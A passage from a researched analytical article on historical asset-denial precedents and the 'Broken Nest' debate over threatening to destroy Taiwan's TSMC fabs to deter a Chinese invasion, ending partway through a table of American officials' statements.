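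In April 1939 British trade envoys warned the Swedes that Britain might have to destroy the same mines if war broke out. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, British officials believed that German production would stop within months without Swedish ore, which was a great exaggeration. The threat gave Sweden a reason to guard the mines against Britain as well as Germany.

Britain tried to interrupt the ore shipments but never attacked the Swedish mines themselves. It laid naval mines in Norway's coastal waters and wrecked port installations at Narvik, which handled much of the ore. It also planned to sabotage the Swedish port of Oxelösund, but Swedish police arrested the agent in charge in April 1940. The damage at Narvik significantly reduced how much ore could be shipped from there, but Germany could still collect ore from Sweden's Baltic ports.

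### Switzerland's Alpine tunnels

Germany's main interest in Switzerland was the routes through it. The Gotthard and Simplon rail tunnels connected Germany with its ally Italy, which needed German coal because Britain had cut off supplies by sea. The Swiss state railway ran both tunnels, although part of the Simplon lies in Italy.

After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy almost surrounded Switzerland. The Swiss could not expect to win a war alone, but they could try to make their country not worth conquering. Weapons and Warfare lists three assets they had for this: the mountains, the tunnels and their soldiers' willingness to fight.

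General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander, left light forces near the borders and moved most of the army into a mountain stronghold around the tunnels. According to *The Swiss "War"*, a newspaper account from September 1945, the army would have blown up both tunnels if Germany attacked, and Switzerland had also prepared to destroy its industries. The plan meant abandoning the five main towns and most of the population. The authorities told civilians they would have to stay where they were and troops would stop any mass attempt to enter the stronghold.

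Switzerland kept most of the details secret but left some fortifications in plain sight to discourage an attack, according to The Swiss Times' *Why Swiss borders were 'rigged to blow' at any moment*. So Germany could know that it risked losing the tunnels, but not how to save them. The 1945 account calls "the certain loss of the chief prize" a formidable deterrent.

Historians disagree about what kept Germany out of Switzerland. The German historian Schäfer, cited by Swissinfo, says one of the main reasons was the armistice between France and Germany. He argues that if the fighting had continued, German troops would have invaded Switzerland to reach the south of France quickly. Guisan adopted the new plan only in July 1940, after the armistice, so it cannot explain why Germany did not invade during the French campaign. It could have mattered later, when German officers were drawing up invasion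 plans.

As in Sweden, Germany got much of what it wanted without invading. German and Italian freight kept moving through the tunnels, and Switzerland supplied Germany with hard currency. An invasion would have stopped the trains, perhaps for years.

At the end of the war, the German army planned to blow up the Simplon Tunnel, but the tunnel survived. The Swiss National Museum's *Wehrmacht planned to dynamite Simplon Tunnel* (2020) describes how Italian partisans burned the explosives, which were still lying in the open at Varzo, on the Italian side. Demolition plans can fail when the people nearby want to use the asset after the war.

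The Swiss kept preparing demolitions during the Cold War. Swissinfo reported that about 1,000 important tunnels and bridges had a system of bunkers and explosives. After a fire in the Gotthard road tunnel in 2001, the authorities removed an explosives depot near its southern entrance. Keeping explosives on site makes a threat more believable because less is left to do when war comes, but it endangers people in peacetime.

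### The secret plan for Gulf oil

In 1948 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the Allies could not expect to hold the Middle East's oil against a determined Soviet attack. The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) proposed destroying the refineries, storage tanks and pipelines before Soviet troops arrived, and plugging the wells with concrete to keep the oil in the ground for later use. Workers could wreck the surface equipment within hours, but plugging the wells would take 30 to 60 days.

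President Truman approved a revised policy, NSC 26/2, in January 1949. It allowed demolition only as a last resort and left well-plugging for further study (National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948)). Officials were to store the explosives in the oil fields in quantities that would "not arouse suspicion".

American companies owned the oil facilities in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, and a British company owned those in Iran. Western firms shared the facilities in Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar. The council's staff acknowledged that the United States had no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its natural resources without its consent. They still advised that King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia should learn of the plan only if the US secretary of state decided to tell him.

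The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) records a September 1952 meeting at which British officials told the Americans why they wanted secrecy. Britain had promised to defend the Middle East, and Arab governments would not cooperate if they learned that it was also planning for their countries to be overrun.

By January 1953 there were enough explosives in Saudi Arabia to carry out the demolition plans for the oil fields and refinery. The plans for Bahrain were complete and needed about 100 people. Aramco, the American company in Saudi Arabia, estimated it would need 24 hours to brief its staff and another 24 to do the work. The American plans called for selective destruction, and one version aimed to put the facilities out of use for 6 to 12 months. Britain, which was responsible for Iran and Iraq, planned to destroy its targets completely.

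The oil companies helped with the planning but would not take responsibility for the demolition. They feared that the host states would revoke their concessions to produce oil if the plans leaked. They also believed they had no right to order employees to take part, so American officials planned to ask employees to volunteer as individuals when the time came. Some companies wanted letters stating that a government had requisitioned their property, partly so they could claim compensation.

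In July 1952 Aramco refused to do further surface demolition work and asked the U.S. government to remove the explosives from its land. Officials left them there because moving them seemed more likely to reveal the plan than leaving them. By the end of 1953 the United States could no longer keep its plans for Saudi Arabia up to date, because Aramco would not help without the Saudi government's agreement, which Washington had not obtained (National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953)).

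Britain had lost all access to Iran's oil facilities after Iran nationalised the industry in 1951. British planners thought it impracticable for troops to demolish the facilities without the British company's employees to guide them, so they turned to bombing. They expected an attack on the refinery at Abadan to kill many people. They also considered nuclear weapons in case suitable conventional ones were unavailable, according to the National Security Archive's *Britain considered nuking Middle East oil fields if USSR invaded, documents show* (2016).

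British planners also remembered a failure in Iraq during the Second World War. Troops and oil company staff had completed some demolition work there but put off other tasks until enemy forces were close. By then Iraqi authorities had placed guards on the installations and were watching the British staff, who could no longer carry out the work.

These preparations could deter the Soviet Union only if its leaders knew about them. Soviet spies inside the British government might have told them, but there is no evidence in the published documents that Moscow knew or changed its plans. Americans first read about the policy in Everly and Crumpley's *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (1996), an article in the Kansas City Star. Historians still do not know whether the Saudi kings of the period were aware of it.

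By December 1953 American planners thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to be able to use the oil for operations outside the region. They cared more about saving the oil for later and keeping fuel from Soviet troops nearby, and did not intend the plan as a deterrent. IranWire reports that President Eisenhower adopted a new policy in 1957 that emphasised plugging wells and left the US military to destroy any that Soviet forces seized. The local governments still had not been told about the plan.

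### The French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir

Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, has compared destroying Taiwan's fabs to Britain's attack on the French fleet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In June 1940 France signed armistices with Germany and Italy. Both countries declared that they did not intend to use French warships, but Britain feared that they would use them against it. Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the French navy, had already issued secret orders to keep the ships out of enemy hands.

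On 3 July a British force confronted the French ships at Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in Algeria. *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir* (Varley, 2024) describes the four choices the British gave the French commander, Admiral Gensoul. He could join Britain in the war, sail to a British port and send his crews home, take the ships to the French West Indies and disarm them there, or sink them within six hours. Gensoul rejected all four and showed the British Darlan's orders. French ministers and admirals did not believe that Britain would attack, despite repeated demands and a deadline.

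The British opened fire just before 6 p.m. The firing lasted nine minutes, according to The National Archives' *Mers-el-Kébir*. They sank one battleship, damaged five other ships and killed 1,297 French servicemen. The battleship Strasbourg, one of the two ships the British Cabinet most wanted to destroy, escaped to Toulon.

The attack kept some of the ships from Germany, but it did not deter anyone. Germany had not threatened to seize the fleet that day, and Varley gives no evidence that the attack made Germany drop a plan to do so. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, also wanted to show Americans that Britain would keep fighting, and American newspapers approved of the attack.

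In response, France broke off relations with Britain, considered declaring war and moved closer to Germany. Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, had advised against the operation, and his staff had warned that it would prompt Germany to seize the rest of the French fleet.

Germany did not try to seize the fleet until November 1942, after it had occupied southern France. The French crews then scuttled their ships at Toulon, including the Strasbourg, as Darlan had promised. He told Churchill that this proved him right. The scuttling does show that the French were willing to sink their own ships, but Britain could not have known that for certain in July 1940. It also shows that an owner's plan to destroy an asset can prevent its capture but fail to deter the attack.

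On the day of the attack at Mers-el-Kébir, Britain settled a similar dispute at Alexandria in Egypt without violence. Admiral Cunningham ignored an order from London and kept negotiating with his French counterpart, Admiral Godfroy. Their first agreement collapsed when Godfroy heard about the attack, so Cunningham appealed directly to the French sailors. Under pressure from his crews, Godfroy agreed to unload his ships' fuel and make them unfit for combat. Britain could check this, and France kept its ships.

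### What carries over to the fabs

Sweden and Switzerland offer the most encouraging precedents for a threat by Taiwan. Both controlled the assets at risk, made the danger known, and were not invaded. But both also gave Germany a good reason to prefer peace. China buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but American export controls keep it from buying the best AI processors. China would therefore have less to lose if the newest fabs were destroyed than Germany would have had if Sweden had destroyed its mines, unless China expected the controls to end.

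China also wants Taiwan for more than its factories. David Sacks argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article that China would be just as determined to control the island if Taiwan were a poor farming society. If he is right, C is large and losing the fabs is unlikely to decide whether China invades. Threatening to destroy them could still make a difference if China's leaders were close to undecided.

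Destroying the fabs would do more lasting harm than the earlier plans. The American oil plan aimed for a stoppage of 6 to 12 months, and the ore in a wrecked Swedish mine would have stayed in the ground. Replacing TSMC's most advanced fabs would take years. The threat is therefore more serious if China believes it, but it is also harder to believe, since Taiwan would be destroying its most valuable industry and cutting off its friends' supply of chips. At Mers-el-Kébir, France ignored a threat that would have hurt Britain much less to carry out, because French leaders could not imagine Britain doing it.

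Taiwan would also need the company's help. The government owns only about 6% of TSMC, and foreign investors hold most of the rest. Like the oil companies, TSMC might refuse to prepare its fabs for destruction or to order its employees to take part. Taiwan's government could requisition the fabs in wartime, a power the United States did not have over the refineries in Saudi Arabia. It would still need people willing to destroy them, and some engineers might protect the machines in the hope of keeping their jobs.

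Any plan that depended on a decision during the invasion would be hard to time. An early order could destroy the fabs in a crisis that ended without a war. If the order came late, Chinese troops might already have reached the fabs or communications might have failed, and British officials in Iraq lost their chance by waiting.

An American plan to destroy the fabs would face the same dilemma as the plan for Gulf oil. A secret plan might deny China the fabs but would not deter an invasion. If Washington announced it, China might take it into account, but the Taiwanese could conclude that their main supporter expected them to lose. American officials hid the oil plan from Arab governments for much the same reason. Taiwan could make the threat itself without suggesting that an ally was about to abandon it, although its citizens might object just as strongly.

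The agreement at Alexandria points to a less destructive option. Godfroy's ships stayed afloat, and France could have made them ready for war again. If someone could disable the fabs' machines in a way their owner could later reverse, Taiwan would lose less by carrying out the threat, so China might find it easier to believe. But a captor would also try to reverse the damage, and nobody would be there to stop it, as the British were at Alexandria.

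## The 2021 "Broken Nest" proposal to threaten the fabs' destruction

In November 2021, Jared McKinney of the US Air Force's Air University and Peter Harris of Colorado State University proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Their paper, "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan", appeared in *Parameters*, the quarterly journal of the US Army War College, and gave their own views rather than the government's. It was the college's most-downloaded paper of the year, according to the Taipei Times, and much of the later argument about sabotaging the fabs responds to it.

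The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris wanted China's leaders to believe that conquering Taiwan would leave China worse off than peace would, even if the war went well.

### Why they doubted that denial still works

For decades the United States deterred an invasion mainly by making it likely to fail. In 1950, for example, President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. McKinney and Harris argued that China's military had since become strong enough that it could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. The Chinese analyst who told them about the 14-hour target for an invasion also said that China's planners expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. China might therefore hope to finish the conquest before those forces could stop it.

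More American forces in the region could make a quick Chinese victory less certain. But China would build up its own forces in response, and McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could easily win that arms race. They also rejected threatening a wider war that would include strikes on the Chinese mainland. Such a war could turn nuclear, so Beijing might not believe that Washington would start it.

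Other American strategists disputed this starting point. In a podcast about McKinney and Harris's article, Roger Cliff, a research professor at the Army War College, said he had concluded in a 2015 study that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term. He thought the United States could keep it that way without an all-out arms race if it concentrated on a few key capabilities. Cliff also summarised a written reply by Eric Chan, a strategist at US Air Force headquarters, who argued that American restraint would not prevent an arms race because China had been arming rapidly for 25 years, even while the United States was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan.

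If Cliff is right, threatening to destroy the fabs is less necessary, but it could still add to deterrence. His study is more than ten years old, though, and China's forces have grown a great deal since then.

### Making Taiwan "unwantable"

McKinney and Harris proposed deterring China through punishment instead of denial. They reasoned that China's leaders compare what China would lose by attacking with what it loses by leaving Taiwan's status unsettled. They wanted to make attacking more damaging to China and restraint less so.

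McKinney and Harris wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable" to Mao Zedong's successors. They took this aim from a 1975 conversation in which Mao told Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable" and full of counter-revolutionaries.

The threat to the fabs was one part of a larger package:

- Taiwan would buy more weapons suited to stopping a landing, such as mobile rocket launchers and sea mines, and prepare its people to resist an occupation.
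- Taiwan and the United States would plan to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded.
- Taiwan would publicise plans to fire missiles at chip fabs on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai.
- The United States and its allies would prepare sanctions in advance, above all on chip exports to China.
- Japan and other neighbours would threaten to build up their forces. Washington might even signal that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons.

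McKinney and Harris chose TSMC because China depended on it. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020. Without TSMC, they argued, China's high-tech industries would halt during a war, and the shortage would last for years after it ended. That would threaten the Communist Party's promises of growth and stability, including its modernisation goals for 2035 and 2049.

In a December 2021 podcast about McKinney and Harris's article, McKinney said harm to the chip industry was not "in itself likely to deter a Chinese invasion". He expected it to work only alongside the plan's other measures. Much of the later debate, however, treated the threat to TSMC as the whole plan.

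Some of those measures would carry their own risks. In *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (The National Interest, 2022), Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau pointed out that Taiwan would have to justify missile attacks on civilian factories under the law of armed conflict. They also asked whether Taiwan would have to destroy TSMC's own fabs in China.

McKinney and Harris paired the threats with reassurance. They wanted Washington to state clearly that it regards Taiwan's status as undetermined and has no plan to support its independence, while still opposing any use of force. China's leaders would then have less reason to fear that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good. Chan replied that the United States was already giving these assurances, and Cliff agreed. Chan also cited polls in which most Taiwanese favoured keeping the island's ambiguous status, so he doubted that China had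 more and more to lose by holding back.

McKinney and Harris admitted some of their strategy's drawbacks. It accepts that China can probably conquer Taiwan, and it requires planning to wreck Taiwan's own industry at great cost. It also depends on the United States doing nothing that China would consider an act of war. They thought these drawbacks were less harmful than a war between two nuclear powers.

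### A threat borrowed from science fiction

McKinney later explained that the idea came from both the silicon shield and "dark forest" deterrence, a concept from Liu Cixin's Chinese science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels.

In the novels, civilisations across the universe hide from one another like hunters in a dark forest, because a stranger is likely to destroy any that reveals its position. Earth holds off an invasion by the stronger Trisolarans by threatening to broadcast the location of their home world. The broadcast would also reveal Earth's location, and both worlds would probably die. McKinney thought Taiwan could similarly threaten to destroy its EUV machines, which would gravely harm both sides if carried out.

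The novels also show how such a threat can fail. The deterrent holds for decades while the Trisolarans believe the man in charge of the broadcast would send it. When a gentler successor takes over, they attack within minutes, and she cannot bring herself to send the broadcast.

Taiwan would find it even harder to frighten China, because losing TSMC would damage China's economy but not destroy the country, and would probably hurt Taiwan much more.

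### Would a defeated Taiwan carry out the threat?

Before an invasion, Taiwan gains if China believes Taiwan would wreck the fabs. Once Chinese troops control the island, the threat has failed, and destroying the fabs cannot undo the invasion. It would put tens of thousands of TSMC employees out of work, along with many more people at its suppliers, and they would still have to live under the occupation. A government that cared about them would be tempted to leave the fabs alone. China's leaders can foresee this, and if they expect Taiwan to relent, the threat will not deter them.

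Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist who has lived in Taiwan for decades, gave reasons for not carrying out the threat in a reply to McKinney and Harris. If allies freed Taiwan, he wrote, the world would need the fabs. If they did not, a working economy that kept Taiwanese people employed would be an important basis for resisting Chinese rule.

Taiwan might still carry out the threat. If its allies were still fighting, wrecking the fabs could keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. People also sometimes destroy what they value rather than let an enemy have it, as French crews did when they scuttled their fleet at Toulon in 1942. But that did far less damage to French livelihoods than wrecking the fabs would do to Taiwanese ones.

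McKinney and Harris wrote that China's leaders "must absolutely believe" that an invasion would lead to the industry's destruction, and that deterrence would fail if they doubted that Taipei would follow through. Mendis and Yau quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, as writing that persuading other countries of one's intentions requires having those intentions, "even deliberately acquiring them". Strategists call this pre-commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to carry out a threat that one would be tempted to drop when the time came.

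### Triggers, promises and delegation

McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs after an invasion "was confirmed". McKinney repeated in the December podcast that Taiwan would have to be willing to develop such a device. The device would make the threat more believable because a defeated government would have no chance to change its mind.

The device could also go off by mistake. It would have to tell an invasion apart from a large military exercise, a cyberattack or an earthquake, and McKinney and Harris did not say how. If the device had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18%. An accident in peacetime would do the most harm, because it would destroy the fabs while Taiwan still had full use of them.

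Requiring an official to confirm the alarm would make an accident less likely, but it would also give the government a chance to back down. China could also try to get around the device by disabling it before attacking, or by starting with a blockade or the seizure of a small island, which might not count as an invasion. Or it could fake an invasion so that Taiwan would destroy its own industry.

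McKinney and Harris also wanted Taiwan's leaders to promise publicly that they would not let an adversary gain control of the fabs. They cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support among voters at home. The risk of this loss, which political scientists call an audience cost, makes the threat more believable.

The argument that voters would punish a leader for breaking the promise to destroy the fabs fits Taiwan poorly. After a conquest there might be no more free elections, and many voters would be relieved that the fabs had survived. A later president could also withdraw the promise. A president who had made it might feel pressure to destroy the fabs too early, in a crisis that looked like the start of an invasion but wasn't.

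Delegation would give the decision to someone with less reason to hold back, such as a military unit with standing orders, an ally or a foreign company. The military unit could act even if the government had fallen or lost contact with it. But its commander might act too early if an ordinary breakdown cut off communications, and the more people who could give the order, the greater the chance that one of them would give it wrongly.

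China might find it easier to believe that an ally would destroy the fabs, since the ally would not have to live under the occupation. But the ally would follow its own interests and might destroy the fabs while Taiwan still hoped to save them. If American forces did it, China would probably consider that an act of war, which McKinney and Harris wanted to avoid. McKinney later preferred a software shut-off involving the Dutch government and ASML, partly because he thought it would not be triggered by accident.

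McKinney and Harris proposed offering refuge to chip engineers in order to save the skills needed to rebuild the industry elsewhere. The offer might also make the threat more believable, because engineers who knew that they and their families could leave would have less reason to protect the fabs.

### A worked example

A slightly larger version of the model used for the Swedish mines and the French fleet, which adds what China would lose if the fabs stopped, shows when the threat would change China's decision. China attacks if

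V − C + (1 − p)F − pL > S.

Here V is the value to China of taking Taiwan, C is now the cost of the war, F is the value of capturing working fabs, L is China's loss if they stop, p is the chance that they stop, and S is the value of peace.

These numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from McKinney and Harris or their critics. Let C = 72, F = 15, L = 10 and S = 20. Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance (p = 0.8) that the fabs would stop even without sabotage, because of the fighting, missing parts or a lack of engineers. If China fully believes a threat of sabotage, p rises to 1.

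| Value of taking Taiwan (V) | Payoff from attacking without the threat (p = 0.8) | Payoff with the threat (p = 1) | Value of peace (S) | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 + 3 − 8 = 23 | 28 − 10 = 18 | 20 | The threat deters it |
| 110 | 38 + 3 − 8 = 33 | 38 − 10 = 28 | 20 | It attacks either way |

The threat lowers the payoff by 5 in both rows, but it changes China's choice only when V is between 97 and 102. Below that range China would stay at peace anyway, and above it China would attack despite the threat.

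The threat deters China only if China believes it. At V = 100, the payoff from attacking falls to 20, the value of peace, only when p reaches 0.92. Since the fabs have an 80% chance of stopping even without sabotage, China would have to think it at least 60% likely that Taiwan would wreck them if they survived everything else. At 50%, it would still attack.

The more likely the fabs are to stop without sabotage, the less sabotage adds. It reduces the payoff by at most (1 − p)(F + L), where p is the probability that the fabs stop without it.

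| Chance that the fabs stop without sabotage | Most that sabotage can take off the payoff |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 1.25 |

Mark Liu's claim that nobody could run TSMC by force weakens the case for sabotage, because a threat to wreck the fabs adds very little if China already believes him. The threat matters most if China thinks McKinney is right that Chinese engineers could make captured fabs work well enough to be useful.

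The example also shows why McKinney and Harris wanted reassurance as well as threats. Raising the value of peace from 20 to 25 would deter China at V = 100 without any threat to the fabs. Export controls could have the opposite effect if, as McKinney argues, they leave China with less to lose. With L = 4 instead of 10, China would attack even if it fully believed the threat, because its payoff would be 24, compared with 20 from peace.

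### Beijing wanted Taiwan before it had advanced chips

The most common objection is that China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. Turton, like David Sacks, wrote that China would want the island even if TSMC had never existed. Mendis and Yau noted that China and Taiwan fought in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded.

Turton also looked for precedents, but could not find any country that had invaded another to get a valuable factory, or that had stayed away because the owner threatened to destroy one. He argued that Germany would have taken Czechoslovakia in 1939 even without the Škoda works. Japan knew that the Dutch would wreck their oil fields in Indonesia and attacked anyway. Turton checked the source for McKinney and Harris's Swedish example and found no claim that the warning had influenced Germany.

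His search may have missed successes, because deterrence is easier to see when it fails. Japan's attack left a clear record, but a government that decides against an invasion may leave no evidence of why. Still, without a confirmed success, McKinney and Harris have little historical support.

McKinney and Harris replied to this kind of objection in a March 2022 debate with Chan. Harris said they had claimed only that China had come to depend on Taiwan's chips, so Taiwan could threaten to withhold them, and had never claimed that China wanted Taiwan for its chips. McKinney added in 2024 that China had wanted Taiwan for 75 years but had not invaded because the drawbacks had always outweighed the benefits. He argued that the chip industry had become a factor over the past 25 years, and that an expected "Silicon windfall" would raise the benefits.

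*Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024), a longer study of how to avoid a war over Taiwan, assumes that China would keep its goal of taking the island even after losing a war. It argues that deterrence can only persuade China's leaders to put off an invasion. Chips could affect that timing without being the reason for China's claim to Taiwan, which answers the critics' objection that chips cannot matter because Beijing's aim is older than they are. But the critics may still be right that Beijing values taking Taiwan too highly for the fabs to make a difference.

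### Are the chips worth much compared with a war?

Chan accepted that China might fear losing Taiwan's chips, but objected that its leaders had "already baked in" much of the economic cost of an invasion and would worry more about losing food and fuel. He also thought Xi Jinping cared less about the economy than earlier leaders did, citing Xi's crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private education, all of which had done economic damage.

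Cliff largely agreed about the costs. China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth more than $600 billion a year, or nearly 5% of its economy, and a war would probably end that trade. He thought the destruction of the chip industry would be relatively minor compared with such losses.

McKinney disagreed, saying that no modern state could function without a reliable supply of chips. When Chan said that China made many of its own, McKinney replied that Chinese suppliers met only 10% of demand and that foreign-owned fabs in China relied on imported parts. Other figures from the debate range from 6% to 16%, depending on the year and what is counted. All these figures are several years old, and China now makes more of its own chips.

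McKinney's argument is strongest for the years after a war, because China could eventually resume trade with other countries, but no one else could quickly replace the wrecked fabs. But his point about modern states applies to chips in general, while TSMC is hardest to replace in advanced chips. Many cars, appliances and weapons use older chips that China can make itself.

More fundamentally, Cliff doubted that China could be treated as a single decision-maker weighing gains and losses. Governments are groups, he said, and groups often make choices that would look irrational in one person. China's leaders also care about staying in power, which can conflict with the national interest. He thought formal control of Taiwan would be almost entirely symbolic, so an outsider could not calculate how much they would sacrifice for it. He expected them to accept almost any damage if they believed they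 were about to lose Taiwan permanently.

Chan instead wanted the United States to be able to destroy large parts of the Chinese navy and rocket force and cut off China's fuel and food, so that the party would fear losing power. Harris replied that this meant threatening World War III. Cliff thought Chan's approach would be a dangerous escalation and favoured only being able to stop an invasion. He still considered the Broken Nest proposal useful, because anything that made an attack more harmful to China would help deter one.

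In the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, an article on what he calls Taiwan's "silicon dagger", Chan did propose using chips against grey-zone pressure, meaning hostile acts short of open attack, such as flying military aircraft near the island. Taiwan could delay TSMC's investments in China or hold back some exports without admitting why. It could do this in small steps and reverse them, which it could not do after destroying the fabs, so the threat would be easier to believe. Chan acknowledged that such measures would be too mild to stop an invasion.

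### How far chips figure in Beijing's thinking

There is some direct evidence that influential people in China have thought about capturing TSMC. In June 2022 the economist Chen Wenling, a former head of research at China's State Council, said that if the West imposed sanctions as severe as those on Russia, China should seize the company to protect its industrial security. Her remarks suggest that threatening to cut off China's chips could make capturing the fabs more attractive, unless China expected to find them wrecked.

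Chen Feng, a popular Chinese columnist, wrote in December 2022 that Taiwan's chip industry could be a "springboard" for China's economic transformation. He thought it could help China escape the middle-income trap, in which a developing economy stops catching up with richer ones.

McKinney cited both as evidence that influential Chinese thinkers take TSMC into account, but conceded that they might not prove the point on their own. Neither decides whether China goes to war, and two of China's many commentators are weak evidence of how common the view is.

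Evidence about Xi himself is less direct. In the 2022 debate, Harris cited a New York Times report that American intelligence officials believed Xi was concerned about secure access to Taiwan's chips, and that this was part of his thinking about the island. This is a third-hand account of a private opinion. It also suggests that Xi fears losing the chips, which is different from hoping to gain the fabs, though in either case China would have more to lose from sabotage.

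Xi's public statements show he considers chips important. In a 2018 speech quoted in the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), he complained that others still controlled China's "key and core technologies". His government wanted Chinese production to meet 70% of China's demand for chips by 2025 and 80% by 2030. But nothing in these plans concerns invading Taiwan, and they would make China less vulnerable to the loss of TSMC.

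Beijing probably considers the chips when weighing a war, but the evidence does not show that they have ever changed a decision. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris doubted that any conclusive evidence of China's plans existed, so they relied on trends that outsiders could observe. In 2024, McKinney described the effect of threatening the fabs as "on the margin" and hard to measure. This modest claim fits the evidence better than the original hope of making Taiwan unwantable.

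### A sign of abandonment

The proposal might also weaken Taiwan's will to fight, because it assumes China could probably conquer the island. McKinney and Harris acknowledged that Taiwan might be less willing to fight alone if it no longer expected American help. But they thought a shock might be useful, given reports of low morale in Taiwan's armed forces and defence spending of only about 2% of GDP.

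Sacks argued in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that talk of destroying the fabs helps Beijing portray the United States as an untrustworthy partner that sees Taiwan as a pawn. He feared such talk would make Taiwanese people less willing to resist and more likely to support leaders who favoured concessions to China.

Some of this soon happened. According to Hioe (2023), when an American congressman raised the idea in 2023, media outlets, mostly from the pan-Blue camp, which is friendlier to China, used his remarks to suggest that the United States was an unreliable ally. *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (Neal Robbins, SOAS China Institute, 2023) describes a campaign that mixed half-truths and lies with verifiable facts about the proposal.

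McKinney replied that the campaign almost always left out the condition that China would have to invade first. He also said the plan had always been for the United States to support a decision by Taiwan's leaders, not to act alone. The original article does give Taiwan's leaders the main role, but it also proposes that both governments plan the destruction together. Turton, a critic of Beijing, also understood it as a plan for the United States to destroy the fabs, so propaganda was not the only cause of the confusion.

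McKinney also answered critics who feared the damage to the world economy. He wrote that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that sparing the fabs would help other countries only if they were willing to buy chips from occupied Taiwan. To those who said that destruction would lock in the worst outcome, he replied that "that is exactly the point", since a threat that leaves China no hope of working fabs deters it more. This is a good argument for making the threat but a weaker one for carrying it out, because wrecked fabs would be just as useless to a Taiwan that later regained its freedom.

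McKinney and Harris warned that refusing even to consider the threat would show Beijing that Taiwan was unwilling to take risks to defend itself. Mendis and Yau answered that a costly signal isn't necessarily an effective one, and that Taiwan would not strengthen its defence by wrecking its own industry. Chan thought that any Taiwanese leader who backed the plan would be badly damaged politically. If Chan is right, the plan's unpopularity also makes the threat less credible, because China would have reason to doubt that an elected government would prepare to carry it out.

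## American talk of destroying the fabs, and the answers from Taipei and Beijing

An American threat to destroy the fabs would not depend, as the 2021 proposal did, on a Taiwanese government being willing to wreck its own industry. Between November 2022 and February 2024, three prominent Americans publicly raised the idea. None of them held a post in the executive branch at the time or announced a policy. Their remarks still led Taiwanese ministers to say whether they would accept such a strike, and Chinese officials used the idea against both the American and Taiwanese governments.

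### What the Americans said

Robert O'Brien was President Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. On 10 November 2022, he told a conference at the Richard Nixon Foundation that China would have a monopoly over chips if it captured the factories intact, "which I don't think we would ever allow", according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*.

O'Brien went further four months later, in an interview reported in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023). He said the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". When the interviewer asked whether the plants would be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." He did not say who would destroy them or that a plan existed. The interviewer thought that someone who had held O'Brien's security clearance would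 probably know if there was one.

O'Brien visited Taiwan the following week and distanced himself from these remarks at a press conference on 24 March. According to FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023), he said that the industry "isn't going to survive a war with China" and that its people would not want to live under a totalitarian government. He was now predicting what a war would do rather than saying what the United States would prevent. Taiwanese officials accused Semafor of distorting his words, according to a Liberty Times report quoted by Lin, a volunteer on the fact-checking site Cofacts. Semafor's headline went beyond what O'Brien said, but his quoted words suggest American action more strongly than his later explanation does.

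Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, raised the idea on 2 May 2023 at a Milken Institute event in California, after the host asked how American chip policy could deter China. He sat on the House Armed Services Committee and the select committee on competition with China (The Washington Times, 2023). The Taipei Times reported from the full video that Moulton said "one of the interesting ideas that's floated out there" was to tell China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". He offered it as an example, "not because that's necessarily the best strategy", and added that the Taiwanese did not like it. When another panelist objected, he said twice that he was not promoting the idea, but that American policymakers, whom he did not name, were actively debating it.

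Elbridge Colby was the most direct. He had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense in 2017–18 and later co-founded the Marathon Initiative, a think tank. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched", Data Center Dynamics reported. On whether Taiwan should decide, he wrote, "Sorry but that's not just a Taiwanese decision." On 24 February 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes", meaning the minimum required, if China was taking over Taiwan. He ended that post by telling the Taiwanese that losing TSMC would be "*the least* of their problems". Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* reproduces it in full.

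The three men had different events in mind, and the differences affect how much damage a strike would do.

| Speaker | Position when he spoke | What would lead to destruction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, November 2022 and March 2023 | Former national security adviser | Imminent capture of the fabs | The United States and its allies, by implication |
| Moulton, May 2023 | Member of Congress, describing an idea he did not endorse | A Chinese invasion | The United States |
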